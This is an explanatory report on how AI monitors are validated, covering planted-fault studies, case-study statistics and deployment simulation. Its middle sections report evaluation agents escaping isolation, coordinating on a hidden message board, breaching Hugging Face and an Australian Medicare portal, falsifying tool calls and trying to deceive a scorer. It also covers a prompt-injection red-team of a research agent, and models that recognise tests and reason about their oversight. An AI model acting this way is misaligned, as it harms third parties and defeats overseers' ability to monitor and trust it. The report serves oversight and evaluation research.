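Ahmed and colleagues asked the same question about neural networks, where a bug may be in the training data or the training program and show up only as wrong predictions. They collected 86 reproducible bugs from four public datasets, excluding any that crashed the program, and made two kinds of mutant from the repaired version of each. For *pre-training* mutants, they changed the data or the training program, for instance by introducing wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate, and then trained the network. For *post-training* mutants, they changed the finished network directly, for instance by altering some of its weights.

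Training has a random element, so Ahmed and colleagues trained each model five times and estimated how likely each test input was to expose the fault. They then calculated two measures. *Coupling strength* is the probability that an input which exposes the mutant also exposes the real bug. *Intersection over union* is the overlap between the inputs that expose the mutant and those that expose the real bug, divided by all the inputs that expose either.

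A simplified example shows why both measures are needed. Suppose 40 inputs expose a mutant, 80 expose the real bug, and 20 expose both. The coupling strength is 20/40, or 0.5, which looks reasonable. But the overlap is 20 out of 100 distinct inputs, or 0.2, and three-quarters of the inputs that expose the real bug don't expose the mutant.

The actual results were close to these numbers. Most types of pre-training change had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Their median overlaps were only about 0.15 to 0.25. Post-training changes did worse on both measures, with median overlaps below 0.2. Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 bugs. Ahmed and colleagues settled ties in favour of pre-training, which inflates that count somewhat, but statistical tests on the paired medians also showed a clear advantage for pre-training mutants.

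How a tester inserts a fault therefore affects how realistic it is, and the more realistic method takes longer. According to earlier work that Ahmed and colleagues cite, post-training mutants need about 1/150 of the time that pre-training ones do. Bugs in the data were also harder to imitate than bugs in the program, with lower coupling and overlap that stayed below 0.4.

These figures describe test inputs for ordinary neural networks, so they can't be used to estimate how well an agent monitor would perform. A comparable experiment for the airline would run the same version of its auditor, at the same threshold, on planted false claims and on false claims that real agents had made without any tampering. People would label both sets without knowing the auditor's verdicts. Testing monitors for deliberate misbehaviour requires a similar comparison between models trained to misbehave and models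 that came to misbehave without being trained to. A fault that is trained into a model may leave traces that make it unusually easy to detect, or it may be narrower than one that arises on its own.

### Equal scores from different evidence

An auditor might score equally well on planted and real faults but rely on different evidence for each. A change in either kind of evidence could then make the scores diverge. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to check for this in driving systems, which engineers often test on synthetic images. A steering model may choose the same angle for a real road and a synthetic copy, but base it on the lane markings in one and an artefact in the sky in the other.

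Their method compares matched images:

1. Take a real frame from a driving dataset and a synthetic image of the same scene from the same camera position.
2. Give both to a perception system whose weights stay fixed, and compare the outputs.
3. For each image, search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the output by a set amount. The size of the change at each point forms a *decisive map*, which indicates the parts of the image that the output depends on.
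4. Compare the two maps.

The map *M*(*x*) is the absolute difference between the original image *x* and the altered image *x*\*, averaged over the colour channels. Safaei and colleagues average each map onto a 16-by-16 grid and take the mean squared difference between the maps of the real and synthetic images. A low value means the system relied on similar parts of the two images. They also group the map by type of object, such as road, pole or sky, to see which objects the system has come to rely on more or less.

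The study applied this method to 96 pairs of scenes, ten image generators and three perception systems, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The systems predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. In 426 evaluations (14.8%), the synthetic image looked faithful and the output agreed well, but the decisive evidence had moved. Ranking the cases in the same way would produce 13.5% by chance if apparent fidelity and evidence were unrelated.

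The 14.8% therefore does not measure how often perception systems are right for the wrong reason, because most of it follows from how the ranking works. The rank correlations are more informative. If agreement between outputs guaranteed agreement between maps, the distance between maps would fall steeply as the outputs came closer. The correlations were only +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines, so the closeness of two outputs was almost no guide to the closeness of their maps.

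The lack of correlation could also be explained by maps that were mostly noise, so Safaei and colleagues planted a fault of their own. They trained one copy of the steering model to steer by a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed with the original model equally well. The first copy's decisive map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, while the second copy's stayed below chance. The first copy's map was also 2.1 times as far from the original model's map as the second copy's was.

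This shows that the method can detect a change of evidence that doesn't show in the outputs, at least in the steering model. An equivalent construction didn't work for the other two systems. Another check was to compute the maps with a simpler technique. The distances from the two techniques agreed closely for drivable area (rank correlation 0.87), but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). So no system is supported by both the planted patch and the second technique. The general finding that outputs reveal little about evidence is better supported than any single map, but it comes from only a few driving scenes.

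An engineer could apply the same idea to the airline's auditor by pairing a planted false claim with a real one of the same kind, then removing or replacing one step of each trace at a time to see when the verdict changes. The test might show that the auditor caught the planted claim because of the contradictory look-up but caught the real one because of the passenger's angry reply. It would then probably miss the next real false claim if the passenger didn't notice it. Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a mismatch of this kind as a reason to distrust the simulated evidence or look more closely, but they don't treat a match as establishing safety.

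### Why testers can't simply wait for real faults

Testing only on real faults is often impractical. At 30 faults per 100,000 conversations, the airline would need about 333,000 conversations to collect 100 faults. Someone would also have to label the conversations the auditor had not flagged, or a random sample of them, to find the faults it missed. Even reported faults can be hard to use. Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3.48% of GitHub issues and 2.93% of Stack Overflow posts about deep-learning faults were reproducible. Where a fault could injure someone, it is unacceptable to wait for enough real examples to test the monitor that should prevent it.

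Planting faults at random may not produce the dangerous cases either. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, an early study of driving systems, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks into NVIDIA and Baidu systems running in simulation. None caused a safety hazard. Of the single-bit flips, 1.93% led to wrong driving commands, and the vehicle recovered every time.

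Jha and colleagues give three reasons. The software recalculated its state 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error had little time to reach the controls. Other components smoothed out sudden changes in sensor readings and commands. And many road scenes leave enough room that a mistake does no harm.

They then searched for the combinations of fault and scene that would matter. Their measure of safety was the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop:

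δ = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>

A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. Simulating all 98,400 candidate faults would have taken 615 days. Instead, Jha and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how an error in one part of the system affects the others, and used it to predict δ after each fault. The network selected 561 faults in less than four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards when injected. All 460 came from 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In one case, another car had just changed lanes, which reduced δ from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash.

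The 5,000 random injections produced no hazards for a monitor to detect. The selected faults produced 460, which can be used to measure a monitor's sensitivity. But although 82% of the selected faults were dangerous, that figure doesn't show how often such faults happen on the road. Calculating the monitor's precision in use requires that frequency, which has to be measured in real driving.

Developers can include the limits of a synthetic test in the claim they make from it. *SEAL-DT* (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for building digital twins for security work and tests it in five simulated scenarios. A digital twin is a software model that tracks the state of a real system. In one scenario, an attacker imitates a police vehicle entitled to priority and sends forged requests to a traffic signal. The simulation must detect the attack and keep the requests from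 changing the lights.

In the standard run, the detector caught all three forged messages. When the attacker sent 50 in quick succession, the message queue overflowed and 47 never reached the detector, so its recall fell to 0.06. A test on complete records would miss this failure, because the drop came from lost messages rather than worse recognition. Across 100 runs with varied conditions, mean recall was 0.28. No forged message changed the signal in any of these runs, because a separate safety check accepted only requests that had passed validation.

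Reporting only the standard run could have made the detector look perfect. Varlamis and colleagues publish all three recall figures and describe the results as evidence that the framework works as designed in a synthetic model. They expressly don't claim that the results show performance in the field. They list what experts would have to supply before anyone could make that claim, including measurements of real radio channels, the permissions for each message type, and the layout and timing of actual signal controllers.

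## What can a case study from a live deployment show?

Evidence from live deployment often starts with a single case. Suppose the airline's auditor flags a real conversation in which the agent told a passenger that their flight had moved to Thursday. An employee opens the booking database, finds the passenger still on the Tuesday flight and corrects the booking in time.

This case shows that agents make such false claims to real passengers, and that the auditor can report one from the records of a working system. If the auditor's report cites the look-up that returned Tuesday's date, the case also makes it plausible that the auditor works as intended, since the trace contained the evidence its designers expected it to use.

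The airline can't calculate the auditor's sensitivity or false-positive rate from one case. It also can't tell whether another tool would have done better unless that tool examined the same conversations. The success shows only that the auditor can catch something. A miss would have been more informative in one respect, because it would have disproved the claim that the auditor catches everything.

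### Three incidents out of three

Suppose the airline knows of three incidents and the auditor flagged all of them. Its observed sensitivity is 100%, but an auditor with a much lower true sensitivity could easily have the same record. If the incidents are independent and a random sample of all incidents, an auditor with sensitivity *s* catches all three with probability *s*³. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *s* at which that probability falls to 5%:

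*s*³ = 0.05, so *s* ≈ 0.37

An auditor that misses nearly two-thirds of incidents would therefore still catch three out of three about one time in 20. With *n* incidents, all caught, the bound is the *n*th root of 0.05:

| Known incidents, all caught | Lower 95% bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single miss lowers the bound sharply. An auditor that caught two incidents out of three has a lower bound of about 14%.

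The 3/*n* rule for false alarms comes from the same reasoning. If a failure has probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large, but the approximation is inaccurate when *n* is small. For three cases, it gives 100%, while the exact bound is 63%.

### Cases that never enter the count

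Known incidents are rarely a random sample. Suppose the auditor flags 500 of a month's 100,000 conversations, and staff read those 500 and confirm 40 false claims. Precision is 8%. But the staff know only about the false claims the auditor caught, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% however many it missed. Its true sensitivity would be 80% if it missed 10 and 10% if it missed 360. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*.

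Complaints reveal only the missed faults that passengers notice and bother to report. A passenger who arrives on Thursday and has no seat will complain, but one who receives the wrong refund may never notice the error.

Choosing cases after the outcome is known makes the sample even less representative. At 500 flags a month, the auditor raises 6,000 a year, and some will precede a serious complaint by chance. A vendor who searches the year's records for the most impressive warning will therefore find one even if the auditor is unreliable.

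Acting on a warning can also remove the outcome that would have tested it. The passenger whose booking the employee corrected flies on Thursday as planned, so an analyst who looks only at completed journeys will count the flag as a false alarm. A copy of the database from the time of the flag would show whether the flag was correct. But if the auditor warns that an agent is about to issue an unauthorised refund and staff stop the run, such a copy cannot show whether the agent would have issued it.

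### A real system under an arranged attack

Researchers also use "case study" for tests with no real users. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a case study of NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that searches the web and a user's documents and writes a report. AI-Q is a real system that NVIDIA publishes as an open-source blueprint, and in October 2025 it led one category of a public leaderboard for research agents. But the researchers, from NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, tested it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, by inserting hostile content at chosen points in its workflow.

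If a tester plants a hostile document and the final report is unaffected, a later component may have resisted the attack, or the search may never have retrieved the document. Ghosh and colleagues therefore put the hostile content directly into the search results and observed its effect at each later stage. This helps locate weak components, but it doesn't measure how often the search would retrieve such a document in real use.

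The tools that judged whether an attack had succeeded also had access to its objective and the inserted text, which an auditor in live use does not have. AI-Q carries out its steps in a fixed order, rather than using a model to choose the next tool. Ghosh and colleagues value this because it makes the spread of an attack easier to follow, but the results may not apply to agents that choose their own tools.

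The study therefore belongs with the planted-fault tests, though it has the advantage of using a complete working product. It also gives outsiders something to work with. NVIDIA released 10,796 traces, each recording one full run:

| Part of the dataset | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Security attacks | 2,596 | 2,600 |
| Content-safety attacks | 2,200 | 2,200 |

Of the remaining 1,200 runs, 800 are further attacks and 400 are benign. Another team can run its own auditor on all of these, but 400 benign runs is a small sample for measuring false alarms. Even an auditor that flagged none of them could have a false-positive rate of up to 0.75%, or 750 false alarms in every 100,000 benign runs.

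### What monitoring recorded before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had consequences that no tester had arranged. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation with ExploitGym, a test of models' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment that was supposed to keep its agents apart from each other and from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, though the company was not part of the test.

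OpenAI's technical report on the incident records several earlier signals, and the alert that eventually led investigators to the breach:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July response were unaware of the board's existence |
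| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, an alert led responders to a compromised internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the runs and linked its agents to the breach the next day |

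Whether OpenAI's monitoring caught the incident depends on how the fault is labelled. If the fault is that agents were breaking out of their isolation, the alerts of 27 June and 5 July correctly reported it before the breach. If the fault is that agents were attacking another company, OpenAI describes no alert for it. Even the alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI treats as separate from the events that led to the breach. Because there is only one incident, the observed sensitivity is 100% under the first label and zero under the second.

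Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one are different failures for validation. On 27 June, the tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the right evaluation but decided to let the run continue. A more sensitive monitor might not have changed that decision.

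OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face partly by accident. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this episode from OpenAI's conference presentation as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

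Hugging Face had detected the breach independently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system in which a language model sorts security signals to separate real problems from daily noise. Connections between those signals exposed the intrusion. This is good evidence that such a diagnostic can report a real attack by AI agents in live use. The disclosure doesn't give the number of false alarms or missed intrusions, so we can't estimate either rate from it.

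Hugging Face detected the attack and knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model powered the system or who was running it. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI identified its models as the ones involved, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What investigators could reconstruct

Investigators recovered much, but not all, of what happened. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face describes these as the actions "we were able to recover". Its investigators combined the company's platform records with logs from a sandbox the agents had used.

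A separate investigation had access to the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

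METR's team also estimated how much was missing. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196, including some duplicates, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. To test the coverage, the team tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and concluded that agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of relevant board activity. This check is better evidence of completeness than the number of transcripts, but it can't show that nothing is missing. Tracing all 100 messages would still leave an upper bound of 3% on the share sent by agents outside the dataset.

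Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, all in small and obvious trials. METR's team found no successful deletion of messages or logs but couldn't rule it out. An auditor that relies on traces has the same weakness if the agent can alter them.

The team had too much material to read itself, so it delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis played down an agent's plainly malicious change to private code. METR is therefore less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

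The two accounts also differ in emphasis on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR's team concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could deceive it. Under either account, the logs are enough to score a diagnostic that reports an unauthorised login, but scoring one that claims to identify an agent's motive would require a label the investigators agreed on.

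Despite its size, the attack is also a poor source of independent test cases, because the 700 attacking agents shared discoveries and instructions. Of 30 agents that METR's team sampled at random, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. If a monitor flagged all 700 agents, the 3/*n* rule would limit its miss rate to about 0.4% only if the agents were independent. For predicting whether the monitor would catch the next incident, the attack is closer to one case than to 700, and the lower bound on the detection rate after one success out of one is 5%.

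### Would a newer monitor have caught it?

OpenAI also monitors its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that these monitors did not run on the evaluations in the incident, and that the monitoring system now in use would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That is useful evidence that the agents' reasoning contained signs of trouble early enough to matter, but much weaker evidence about how the monitor will perform in future. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI has tuned and tested it on the same case. Similarly, the auditor in the airline example would do well on last month's false claims if its developers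 had just rewritten its instructions to catch them.

Another of OpenAI's checks used auto-review, in which a second model examines an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Because all the runs came from the incident, the experiments can't show how often auto-review would interrupt harmless work. The transcripts given to METR's team would have the same limitation if used as test data, because each was selected for its connection to the message board or the intrusion. METR's investigation didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or seek to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, so METR's findings don't independently support either result.

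A fairer retrospective test would apply a version of the monitor from before the incident, unchanged, to all the ExploitGym runs from that week. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. The test would show how many of those agents the monitor flagged and how early it flagged the attackers, though it would still cover only one incident.

Future alerts may be harder to score because OpenAI now expects responders to act on them quickly. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is sensible for safety, but it can prevent the breach that would have confirmed the alert. Reviewers can still judge whether the agent had already broken a rule when the alert came.

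### The incident that nobody had counted

The Hugging Face breach came to light within days because Hugging Face noticed it. An earlier incident took much longer to emerge. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

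OpenAI found the incident in a review that it began after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from government emails and messages:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
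| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

A list of OpenAI's known incidents at the end of July would not have included the Medicare access. A monitor that caught the Hugging Face breach but missed the Medicare access would therefore have scored one out of one in July and one out of two in August, even though the monitor hadn't changed. The new total may also be incomplete. The review covered billions of runs, far too many for people to read, so it must have relied on some automated search, which could also miss incidents.

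The Australian government also checked the agents' contact with three other public websites and concluded that it was normal use. These cleared cases are useful because accounts of incidents often leave them out. But they can't provide a false-positive rate without a count of all the harmless runs that the review searched.

### What would make a case study stronger

The airline can avoid many of these problems by making some decisions before it collects any cases. It should freeze the auditor, record its exact version, instructions and threshold, and store each report with a timestamp. Nobody can then adjust the auditor to fit an incident, or later claim that an ambiguous warning was clear. The airline should also define a correct report. If a flag counts only when it identifies the false claim before the passenger travels, a vague warning or one that arrives on Friday is a miss.

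The airline also needs a rule for choosing cases, such as every confirmed false claim between January and June, whether or not the auditor caught it. If it includes only incidents that someone thought worth writing up, it will tend to miss ordinary failures. It should store its records where the agent can't change them, with a copy of the booking database from the time of each flag.

Finally, staff should check a random sample of the conversations that the auditor did not flag. In the earlier example, the auditor flagged 500 conversations, 40 of them correctly, and left 99,500 unflagged. If staff read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations and find no false claims, there could still be about 300 in the whole unflagged group, by the 3/*n* rule. The auditor's sensitivity could then be as low as 40 out of 340, or 12%. If they read 10,000 and find none, the upper limit on missed claims falls to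 about 30, and the lower limit on sensitivity rises to 57%. Unless the airline can find a more efficient way to sample its traffic, staff would have to read 20 times as many conversations as the auditor flagged.

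## Can live traffic be turned into a repeatable test?

A case study covers only the incidents that someone noticed, but an operator also has records of its ordinary conversations. Before replacing its customer-service agent, the airline could take a random sample of these conversations, have the new agent write the next reply in each, and count the false claims. It could test every candidate agent on the same sample, which it can't do with live passengers.

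Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested this idea on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, *deployment simulation*, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. The developer can check the forecast after release by measuring how often the model misbehaves in real use.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

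1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives the *prefix*, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
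4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze a grader for each, in this case a set of instructions for a language model. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

In the paper's notation, *X* → *Y* means that model *X* answers users who were originally talking to model *Y*. The *simulated rate* *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X* → *Y*) is the share of those replies that the grader flags for misbehaviour *c*. It serves as the forecast of *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X*), the share that the same grader flags once *X* is in use. The *symmetric multiplicative error* is the larger of the two ratios between forecast and outcome:

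error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

Suppose the airline forecasts 30 false claims per 100,000 replies. The error is 1.5× whether the real rate turns out to be 45 or 20. A ratio suits rare faults, where a difference of 15 per 100,000 can mean that the problem has doubled. But it treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although an underestimate is usually worse for someone deciding whether to release a model. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues calculate each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of flagged replies out of *N*. No flags in 100,000 replies counts as a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

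The simulation covers a single reply, so it leaves out the user's reaction and the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. An automated process removed identifying information first. The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes enterprise customers, software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the measured rates cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

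Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour concern unsafe content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading.

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses *challenging prompts*, real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these prompts for release decisions. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

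### Which way the rates moved

A developer first needs to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with challenging prompts on nine kinds of unsafe content across three releases:

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation predicted the direction | Challenging prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
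| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| **All** | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The 92% in the first row has become the best-known result. It applies only to large changes, which The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* does not mention. A forum post by the project's members, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the figure to the GPT-5.4 study, but nine of the 13 cases behind it come from the retrospective forecasts. In the four GPT-5.4 cases, the simulation was right in all four and challenging prompts were right in two.

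Three of the six misses by challenging prompts were ties. All three concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the comparison couldn't show a difference in either direction. These ties are a weakness of a small set of difficult prompts, but they differ from results that show a difference in the wrong direction.

A more practical objection is that developers don't know before release which changes will be large. They can instead select the cases where the simulation predicts a large change. Based on the published, rounded rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12, compared with six for challenging prompts. So the simulation keeps most of its advantage when cases are chosen using information available before release.

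### How large the rates were

OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5× in its forecasts of misbehaviour rates. Across 60 pairs, each a model release and a type of misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are weaker evidence for the simulation than they seem, because almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 when assuming no change between models. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

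Williams and colleagues had *preregistered* their main tests, which means that they publicly recorded the hypotheses and the method of analysis in advance. Each test scores a forecast *p* by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast made the observed counts less surprising:

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]

The test averages the difference between two methods' scores over all kinds of misbehaviour. If neither method were better, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one. In the comparison with challenging prompts, there are nine kinds of unsafe content and so 512 combinations. Of these, 24 give such an average, so *p* = 24/512 = 0.047.

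That was the last of three results, because both the simulation and the analysis changed along the way:

| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | *p*, against the previous rate | *p*, against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after improvements to the simulation, with outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections made with outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

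The corrections fixed a programming error that had weakened the challenging-prompts forecasts and a mistyped figure that had weakened the previous-rate forecasts. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison, which speaks well for the researchers. They also say that the 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had already seen the outcomes. The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than challenging prompts do is therefore suggestive. Nearly all the advantage comes from three of the nine kinds of content, and the competing forecasts were rough because each extrapolated from only three earlier models.

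The comparison with the previous rate gives no support to the simulation, but its result depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour:

| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but its results in the other two rows cancelled out that success. It had a smaller error than the previous rate in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The simulation can predict a large change, which the previous rate cannot, but it also adds errors when little has changed.

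Revising the simulation didn't improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, implies a forecast of about 47 harassing replies per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4.

### Environment error and prefix error

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

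They traced the errors by running a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own users. This allows two comparisons:

- *Environment error* is the difference between 5.4 → 5.4 and the real GPT-5.4 rate. The model and the users are the same, so the difference comes from the simulated conditions, such as tools that respond differently.
- *Prefix error* is the difference between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the conditions are the same, so the difference comes from what users of the two models were asking.

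Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, simulation on the new model's own users gives 10, and simulation on the old model's users gives 12. The environment error is 3× (30/10) and the prefix error is 1.2× (12/10). The two partly cancel, so the full error is 2.5× (30/12).

Environment error accounted for most of the largest misses. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be much better, but confirming this will take another round of forecasts and outcomes.

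A developer can do part of this check before a release by simulating the model already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports doing this with GPT-5.4. The simulated and real rates differed on the same traffic, and OpenAI concluded that its estimates sometimes contain "significant biases". Publishing this comparison next to a forecast shows readers roughly how much error to expect, although the bias may differ for the new model.

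Prefix error will matter more when a product changes. If the airline's new agent can also book hotels, last month's conversations will contain few hotel requests. Even without such a change, the real rates varied considerably from week to week. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, they varied more while one model was deployed than between successive models, although OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models then. A test built from sampled traffic can therefore be repeated, but it reflects only the period the sample came from, and Williams and colleagues now think they should have used the most recent conversations.

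### Does the model recognise the test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI researchers report that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which look for deception and other misaligned behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, says that some of the training intended to make OpenAI's o3 model safer at least doubled its evaluation awareness. Better test results after such training could therefore be partly due to the model recognising more of the tests.

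Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 transcripts in three ways. First, they gave each finished transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, a monitor checked whether the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. Third, another monitor looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

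| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

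Two further sets of capability tests gave 98.9% and 99.5% in the first column. The classifier relied mostly on obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions. Its false positives in real traffic were largely school assignments and users' attempts to test what the model could do.

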